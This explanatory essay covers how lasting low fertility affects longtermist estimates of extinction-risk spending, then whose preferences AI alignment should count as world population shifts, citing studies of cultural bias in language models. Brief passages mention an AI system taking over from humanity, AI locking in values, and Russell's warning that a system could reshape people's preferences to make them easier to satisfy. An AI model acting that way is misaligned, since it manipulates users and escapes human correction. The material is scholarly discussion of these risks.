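| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 100 | 0.03 |

Under lasting low fertility, bed nets gain far more lives per dollar than asteroid detection or pandemic preparation, and about as many as AI safety. The AI estimate assumes at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion prevents 1 per cent of such catastrophes. At a 5 per cent chance, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, $100 would gain 1.5 lives, or 60 times as many as bed nets. The argument for working on AI risk can therefore hold even if there are few future people, but only if the risk is fairly high and money reduces it. Greaves and MacAskill had no hard data on how much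 the money would reduce the risk. They also wrote when few funders supported the work, and extra money tends to achieve less as a field grows.

Geruso and Spears draw a different conclusion, because they want many people to live in the future. They worry that a few centuries of decline could leave a population small enough for an ordinary disaster to wipe out, though they don't expect low fertility alone to cause extinction. Some threats, such as a large asteroid, cost the same to deflect however many people are at risk, and a tax of 0.1 per cent on 10 billion people raises more than a tax of 50 per cent on 10 million equally rich people. If their premises hold, depopulation itself endangers the long-term future, and longtermists should fund research into why fertility is falling.

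The asteroid example applies to threats that arise regardless of what people do, and Geruso and Spears leave aside threats that a larger population might make more or less likely. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that an asteroid more than 10 km across hits Earth in the next century at 1 in 150 million, far below any common estimate for engineered pandemics or AI. A world of 10 million people might struggle both to build a dangerous AI system and to defend against one.

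### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that all good lives count equally. He objects that longtermists estimate how many people a region could support when they should estimate how many it is likely to contain. Using Geruso and Spears's projection, he replaces MacAskill's figure of 5 million groups of 10 billion future people with two or three such groups. If that is right, he argues, increasing the number of future people could be orders of magnitude more important than protecting the small number otherwise expected.

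He also objects that the large estimates ignore the risk of extinction in later centuries. If that risk is a constant r per century, a population with 10 billion lives a century can expect

10 billion × (1 − r) ÷ r

future lives, which is 40 billion at r = 20 per cent and about 1 trillion at 1 per cent. Survival can be added to the sum of births in the same way:

S = B ÷ (1 − R × s)

where s is the chance that humanity survives each generation. The table keeps B at 4 billion.

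| Extinction risk per century | Births if R = 1 | Births if R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62 billion | 16 billion |
| 1% | 1.3 trillion | 19.8 billion |
| 0 | no limit | 20 billion |

When extinction risk is high, the expected number of future people is small whatever happens to fertility. Low fertility makes the largest difference when the risk is low. Thorstad points out that longtermists' estimates of the future population stay astronomical only if humanity is passing through a brief dangerous period, after which the risk falls by many orders of magnitude and stays there. Even if this "time of perils" view is right, the estimates also require fertility to return to replacement level.

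Arguments that assume space settlement also depend on birth rates. Thorstad examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity starts to spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light within a thousand years. In that model, spending $1 million to reduce extinction risk is better than spending it on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent a century. Thorstad instead assumes that settlers take a thousand years to fill a planet before anyone wants to move on. Since the next star is about five light-years away, the frontier then advances at only 0.5 per cent of the speed of light, and the risk must be below about 0.15 per cent a century. He still assumes that settlers multiply until each planet is crowded, which no rich country's population is doing now.

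### Does the population recover after a catastrophe?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a catastrophe killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 per cent of people, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would prevent every later generation. The formula for births gives a different answer. Total future births are proportional to B, so if the survivors have the same fertility as before, killing 99 per cent of people removes 99 per cent of future births, and killing the rest removes only the remaining 1 per cent.

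The economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, examine whether the population would recover, using three standard models of fertility. They measure each catastrophe by

long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

Extinction has a ratio of 1, since both shares are 100 per cent. Parfit's argument requires smaller catastrophes to have ratios below 1.

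- If social norms decide family size, a catastrophe that halves the population leaves it half as large as it would have been for ever. The ratio is 1.
- In the model named after Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the population returns to its limit. The ratio is below 1, as Parfit's argument requires.
- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages. Parents can afford more children, but each hour spent on a child costs them more in lost pay. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, losses above about 13 per cent of the population grow over time, so the ratio exceeds 1.

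The Malthusian model fits the present badly, because fertility has fallen as countries have grown richer. Alexandrie and Eden caution against relying on the numbers from their calibration, but they also make a simpler argument. If a nuclear war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all machines and buildings, each survivor would have as much to work with as before. Wages and the economic reasons for having children would not change, so the population would stay half as large as it would have been. If these premises hold, preventing such a war is as valuable as preventing extinction for each present life at stake.

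Alexandrie and Eden then estimate how many lives a $100 donation could add. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs about $40,000 more. At that rate, $100 adds about 0.0022 of a person, which permanently increases the world's population by a fraction of 2.75 × 10⁻¹³. With 10²⁴ future lives, that is 275 billion more lives, over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for pandemics but only about a quarter of their estimate for AI. The number of future people multiplies every estimate equally, so it does not affect these rankings. However, the rankings assume that the Barro-Becker model holds indefinitely, which Alexandrie and Eden themselves consider questionable.

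Their ratio measures value for money only if governments already spend each dollar where it saves the most people alive today, with a separate budget for every kind of catastrophe. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a forum post summarising the version of the paper published in 2025, objects that pandemic spending lowers the chance of mild, severe and fatal outbreaks at the same time. The post concludes that this makes the differences between causes less clear but does not show which cause ranks first.

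### A small chance of a large future

The main reply to all three papers is that the average number of future lives across possible outcomes can be huge even when the most likely number is small. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90 per cent chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of a reversal. The table uses 30 billion future lives if the decline lasts, and Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10¹⁴ if births recover and humanity survives on Earth for a million years.

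| Chance of recovery | Contribution of decline, billions | Contribution of recovery, billions | Average, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 10,000 | 10,027 |
| 1% | 29.7 | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| 0.01% | 30 | 10 | 40 |

With a 10 per cent chance of recovery, the average number of future people is over 300 times the number in the most likely outcome, and 99.7 per cent of that average comes from recovery. Recovery contributes more than decline unless its chance is below about 0.03 per cent. Few demographers would claim to be sure enough about births over the next thousand years to put the chance that low. Alexandrie and Eden similarly accept in a footnote that a future in which resources again limit population could account for most of the average even if it is unlikely.

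The result also depends on the risk of extinction. If that risk stays at 1 per cent a century, recovery leads to about 1 trillion lives instead of 100 trillion. A 10 per cent chance of recovery then gives an average of about 127 billion lives, or 31 billion if the risk is 20 per cent a century. Low fertility alone therefore does not defeat the argument for reducing extinction risk, but low fertility combined with a persistent risk removes most of the multiplier.

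Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 0.01 per cent chance of settling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to the expected number of lives, which makes any estimate of births on Earth irrelevant. A comment quoted on the forum page *Extinction risk and longtermism* faults Thorstad and other academic critics for taking too little account of uncertainty about which model is right. Thorstad does discuss this uncertainty but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if longtermists overlooked several important factors, they have probably overlooked others, and nobody can tell which way those would change the answer.

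### Minds that can be copied

Digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, would not be limited by human birth rates. Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that such a mind could reproduce as quickly as a computer copies software. A population of 1 million that doubled once a year would pass 8 billion in 13 years. The supply of chips and electricity would limit its growth. In Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, digital life raises the number of lives Earth can support by a factor of 10,000.

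Thorstad adds that designers could make digital minds want to expand, so these minds might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. He infers that people who value large populations may want to put the safety of digital minds ahead of human welfare, and leaves readers to judge that conclusion.

All of this depends on whether computers can be conscious and whether such minds would matter morally. Greaves and MacAskill think both are plausible, and they count any descendants of humanity with comparable moral status as human. This complicates their case about AI because, as they acknowledge, an AI system that took over from humanity might fill the galaxy with digital minds. Human extinction would then not reduce the number of future lives to zero, and the loss would depend on how good those lives were. Geruso and Spears allow that digital minds might make human depopulation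 unimportant, but doubt that anyone should be confident that this will happen in the next 300 years.

### Objections to relying on the average

Many philosophers distrust decisions that rest on tiny chances of enormous benefits, a problem they call fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving 1,000 lives for certain with taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways in which their argument could fail.

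They have two replies. The first, from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, considers a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay out than the one before but with a far larger prize. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must at some point reject an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of an arbitrarily small drop in the odds, which also seems unreasonable. The second is that the chances involved may not be so small. People wear seat belts to avoid risks of about one in a million, and Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion could prevent an AI catastrophe with a probability of at least one in 100,000. However, a single $10,000 donation's proportional share of that probability is one in 10 billion.

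That reply covers the chance that the money prevents a catastrophe, but the benefit also depends on many people living afterwards. In the table above, a 0.1 per cent chance of recovery would make the chance of both one in 100 million for the whole $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill concede that such probabilities are partly guesses, but argue that the guesses needed to defeat their argument are unreasonable.

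### The people already alive

Extinction would also kill everyone alive today, and the value of preventing those deaths does not depend on future births, space settlement or digital minds. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, written when 7.6 billion people were alive, argues that even fairly small reductions in risk could be worth their cost for this reason alone. The argument holds even for people who see no value in creating additional happy lives.

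On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions about AI, spending $1 billion on AI safety would save 82,000 of today's 8.2 billion people on average, at about $12,000 each, three times the $4,000 they give for saving a life with bed nets. If the chance of catastrophe were 5 per cent and the money reduced it by the same proportion, the $1 billion would save 4.1 million people, at about $240 each. Comparing the cost per life somewhat favours AI safety, because bed nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. None of these calculations uses an estimate of the population in 2100 or later.

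## Whose preferences would AI systems serve as the population changes?

Preventing extinction would not settle whose wishes a powerful AI system would carry out. Many researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, want such a system to serve the preferences of humanity as a whole. Most of their proposals count the people alive when developers build the system, and the makeup of that group is changing. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15 per cent of the world's population today, and both the UN and IHME project that it will have about a third in 2100.

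### Who gets a say?

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes one of the best-known proposals. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, then act where those wishes agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people can outweigh a muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote.

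Yudkowsky starts from "humanity's billions as they exist today" and lets their improved wishes decide whether to include anyone else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on an AI alignment website, justifies this starting point on the grounds that the living are a simple group to agree on and, unlike the dead, can protest or withdraw their support. The page includes infants partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, a reason that applies equally to a child born a year after the system starts.

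In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, which it should learn mainly from how people behave. In a newspaper article, Russell (2019) says these preferences are in all eight billion people "and in generations yet unborn". But a machine can't learn directly from the behavior of people who don't exist yet, so they count only as far as living people care about them.

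Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, list policy goals rather than propose a voting rule. One goal is that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives should share in its benefits, because everyone bears the risk. Another is that societies should coordinate decisions about creating new beings, which leaves decisions about people not yet born to the living.

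Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers who want an AI system to follow society's values must first settle standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). The system cannot settle standing itself, just as women in many countries first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum expects future generations to lose out unless designers give them standing at the start, because living people usually value the future less than the present. How much less depends on how it is measured. In 41 studies that Baum cites, the yearly rate at which people discount the future ranges from minus 6 per cent to infinity. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, note that future people cannot speak up for their own interests.

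In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from everyone a system will affect. They suggest that others could represent people who cannot easily state their preferences, such as small children. Their definition seems to include people not yet born, though the paper does not discuss them.

Giving every future person one vote would leave today's 8.2 billion people in the minority. They would hold about 21 per cent of the votes if 30 billion people are still to be born, as lasting low fertility would imply, and 0.008 per cent if 10¹⁴ are. Living people would have to cast the remaining votes for the unborn, so how these proxies are chosen would matter more than how the living are counted.

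### How the mix of people changes

The table uses the UN's 2024 edition and IHME's 2020 population forecast.

| Share of world population | 2025 | 2100, UN | 2100, IHME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15% | 33% | 35% |
| of which Nigeria | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| India | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| China | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Pakistan | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Rest of the world | 46% | 41% | 41% |

The UN projects that Africa's share of the world's population will rise from 19 to 37 per cent by 2100, while Asia's will fall from 59 to 45 per cent. It projects that Europe's share will fall from 9 to 6 per cent and Northern America's will stay near 5 per cent.

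The distribution of births changes faster than the distribution of the population. In IHME's 2024 forecast, sub-Saharan Africa's share of the world's births rises from 29.2 per cent in 2021 to 41.3 per cent in 2050 and 54.3 per cent in 2100 (95 per cent interval 47.1 to 59.5). South Asia's share falls from 24.8 per cent in 2021 to 7.1 per cent in 2100. Think Global Health, a news and analysis site, reports that in the same forecast low-income countries have 35 per cent of births in 2100, up from 18 per cent now, and high-income countries have 11 per cent.

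The UN's world total for 2100 is 16 per cent above IHME's, yet the two shares for sub-Saharan Africa are only about 2 percentage points apart. This suggests that shares are more reliable than totals, but that isn't true for single countries. A share is immune only to errors that raise or lower every country's population by the same proportion. The gap between two forecasts of a share is

(UN's figure for the country ÷ IHME's) ÷ (UN's world total ÷ IHME's)

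The UN projects 2.06 times as many people in Pakistan as IHME does, but only 1.16 times as many in the world, so Pakistan's share of world population is about 1.8 times as large in the UN's projection. The UN's figure for Nigeria is 0.60 times IHME's, which makes Nigeria's share about half as large, so the two forecasts differ more on Nigeria's share than on its population. Their shares for sub-Saharan Africa agree partly because their differences over Nigeria and over other countries in the region offset each other. The Wittgenstein Centre's earlier projection implied a smaller share for the region, about 28 per cent.

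Shares are less uncertain within IHME's own model. The interval for sub-Saharan Africa's share of births in 2100 is 23 per cent as wide as the central figure, compared with 45 per cent for the world's total fertility rate.

The population will also be older, with the world's median age rising from about 31 today to about 42 in 2100 in the UN's medium variant. The median age is now about 18 in sub-Saharan Africa and about 43 in Europe, so a minimum voting age shifts influence from younger regions to older ones. Counting only adults would cut sub-Saharan Africa's present weight from 15 to about 11 per cent, since about half of its people are under 18. Baum adds that leaving out children could bias a system's values, because young people tend, for example, to be more accepting of gay people.

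The world's religious makeup changes partly for the same demographic reasons. In 2015 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, projected that Christians would stay at 31 per cent of the world's population until 2050 while Muslims rose from 23 to 30 per cent. Extending the trends to 2100 gave 34 per cent Christian and 35 per cent Muslim. But Pew's estimate for 2020 was 28.8 per cent Christian, partly because many people had left Christianity and partly because Pew had changed how it measured religion in China. Religious shares are less predictable than regional ones because people can change religion during their lives.

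### Weighting one question

Conitzer and colleagues describe a way to put such weights into an AI system. Developers train a model to predict how people with given characteristics would rate a response, then combine the predicted ratings over a sample that represents the whole population. In the simplest version,

overall rating = sum over groups of (group's weight × group's predicted rating)

The same calculation shows how the choice of weights affects the average answer to an opinion question. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, which has polled people in over 100 countries since 1981, ask respondents how important religion is in their lives. Suppose 85 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa answer "very important", along with 70 per cent in India, 90 per cent in Pakistan, 5 per cent in China and 50 per cent elsewhere. These numbers are illustrative, but in the actual survey large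 majorities in Pakistan and Nigeria give that answer and only a few per cent in China do.

Weighting by country gives each of the UN's 193 member states one vote. Weighting by user here assumes that 10 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa and Pakistan use AI systems, 15 per cent in India and China, and 25 per cent elsewhere.

| Who counts | Weight of sub-Saharan Africa | "Very important" |
|---|---|---|
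| Users of AI systems, 2025 | 8% | 50% |
| Everyone alive, 2025 | 15% | 52% |
| Each country equally | 25% | 59% |
| Everyone alive in 2100, IHME | 35% | 62% |
| Everyone alive in 2100, UN | 33% | 64% |
| People born in 2100, IHME | 54% | 69% |

Moving from 2025 to 2100 raises the result by 10 to 11 points, while switching between the UN and IHME projections changes it by less than 2. The choice between counting people, countries or users matters almost as much as the date. A system that followed the majority would behave the same way in every row, although the majority among users is very narrow, while a system that tried to reflect the spread of opinion would behave differently from row to row.

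These figures assume that each region's opinions stay fixed for 75 years, but they will change. If the figure for sub-Saharan Africa fell from 85 to 60 per cent by 2100, the UN row would drop from 64 to 55 per cent, cancelling about three-quarters of the rise. Opinions can change faster than that. In Gallup's polls, American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021. IHME's forecast implies some change, since it assumes African women will get far more schooling, and people with more schooling often answer questions about religion and family differently.

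### Value lock-in

The date when AI systems adopt people's preferences would matter most if values then stopped changing. Value lock-in is a state in which the values guiding powerful institutions or AI systems are very hard to change. In the past, rulers died and their successors interpreted their wishes differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove this source of change, because an institution could store exact copies of the AI systems that run it and consult them whenever its goals seemed to drift.

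Arbital illustrates the danger of locking in one era's values with ancient Greeks who program a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. A lock-in based on present preferences would likewise fix the values of today's population. If each person counted equally, sub-Saharan Africa would have roughly a sixth of the weight in a 2035 lock-in and about a third in a 2100 one. For an early lock-in, whether the designers count people not yet born matters far more than whether the UN or IHME is right, because the projections hardly differ before 2050.

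Yudkowsky's proposal tries to avoid the problem by predicting how people's values would develop and by letting people replace the whole procedure. He rejects giving each person a separate AI that serves only that person's wishes, because nobody could later change the rules for how those AIs interact. He also considers letting someone inspect the outcome before the system starts. An inspection would catch errors, but it would also let people alive at the time veto the future, and he asks whether they should have that power. Americans of 1800, for example, might have rejected much of what Americans of 2000 valued.

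Developers could instead recalculate the weights every few years as the population changes. Conitzer and colleagues' method would allow this, as long as people kept the power to update the system.

### Whose opinions do models reflect now?

Developers do not deliberately build any of these rules into current AI systems. They train language models on text, much of it in English, then adjust them using ratings from a small number of people. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for its influential 2022 work on training models to follow instructions.

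Early studies found a clear tilt towards rich Western countries. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's answers with international surveys and found them closest to opinions in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The same year, Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70). Yan Tao and colleagues later compared five GPT models with national surveys and found that all five resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this study as showing that the resemblance held whatever country the prompt named, but the study found that naming a country improved the match for 71 to 81 per cent of countries in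 the newer models.

In 2025, Nicholas Sukiennik and colleagues tested ten models against the values of 20 countries. The models' answers clustered around moderate positions and matched the United States best. The same year, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. If models mostly give similar answers, changing the weights of existing models cannot do much for people whose views none of them expresses.

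Measurements of how well a model matches a culture's preferences are unreliable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that apparent cultural preferences changed with the format of the question, and that a model's match with a culture on some topics did not predict its match on others. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns against treating a high score for representativeness as real alignment. A model can match the share of people who give each answer without matching how those answers combine in individuals. If half of a country is religious and half supports a welfare state, a model could reproduce both numbers by giving both views to the same simulated people, even if few real people hold both.

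Newer tests try to get closer to how people use AI systems. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gives models invented personal dilemmas instead of survey questions and compares their responses with the World Values Survey to look for a bias towards individualism. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) examines whether naming a country moves a model's answers towards those of its people. It puts 101 survey questions to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, using four kinds of prompt and 13 combinations of country and language, for a total of 21,008 responses. Only one of the 13 combinations, Kenya in English, is from sub-Saharan Africa, so an average over all 13 would give the region a weight of 8 per cent, about half its share of today's world population.

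### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public how AI models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model, then trained a model on the resulting principles. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its written rules for model behaviour, and changed some of the rules.

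A sample of 1,000 people is too small to represent the world in detail. If it were drawn in proportion to population, about 154 people would come from sub-Saharan Africa, and an estimate of their opinion would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If every country were represented equally, about five people would come from each. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for choosing citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect or delegate to representatives. Neither approach includes people not yet born, and the company still decides what to do with the answers.

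### Is counting heads the right rule?

Even an agreed population can produce different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C, four rank them A, C, B, nine rank them B, C, A, four rank them C, A, B, and two rank them C, B, A. Each option wins under one of three well-known voting rules:

- Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
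- Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the rule drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, and B comes first.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys such failures in current training methods and describes alignment as partly a search for fair principles for including different values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel doubts that voting theory can settle who has standing in the first place.

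Minorities may also need more protection than a head count gives them. Arbital describes an approach based on Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which a group can spend its limited influence on the issues it cares about most. In one version, the parties bargain knowing that if talks fail, a randomly chosen person will decide everything. Arbital accepts an objection to this by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Everyone else's expected result from failed talks is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so the 1 per cent can demand almost anything in exchange for a deal.

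Region is a crude guide to opinion. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) examines how social characteristics other than nationality affect the match between models and people across Europe. A young, educated woman in Lagos may agree more with one in Berlin than with her grandfather. Weighting by region would then count other people's views as hers.

Other critics would drop preferences as the standard. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that ethics concerns flourishing lives and what people owe one another, which satisfying preferences does not capture. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that the people affected negotiate standards suited to each system's social role, such as assistant. Population shares would matter less under this approach, but people not yet born still could not take part in the negotiation.

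### Changing who counts

AI systems may also shape the preferences they are supposed to follow. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* warns that a system could have an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A child born in 2050 may learn to talk, study and argue partly with AI systems. If that person's opinions then matched a system's values, the match would be weak evidence that the system served the person well.

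A head count also rewards anyone who can change the size of a population. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes a country that attacks a rival so that an AI system built to follow the values of everyone alive will follow those of the attacker's people. Governments could also use fertility policy, but this would change the count slowly. A country of 100 million people with 1 million births a year would gain about 3 million people if it raised births by 10 per cent for 30 years. Its share of today's world population would rise from 1.21 to 1.25 per cent.

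Copying software would be far quicker. If AI systems themselves had standing, their owners could outvote humanity by making more of them. Baum compares denying AI systems a vote for that reason to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority kept the vote from the black majority, but he accepts that letting them vote could give them control. He cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's proposal not to build AI systems that would deserve standing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the people alive at the start would decide whether to admit AI systems, so the start date would also determine who makes that decision.
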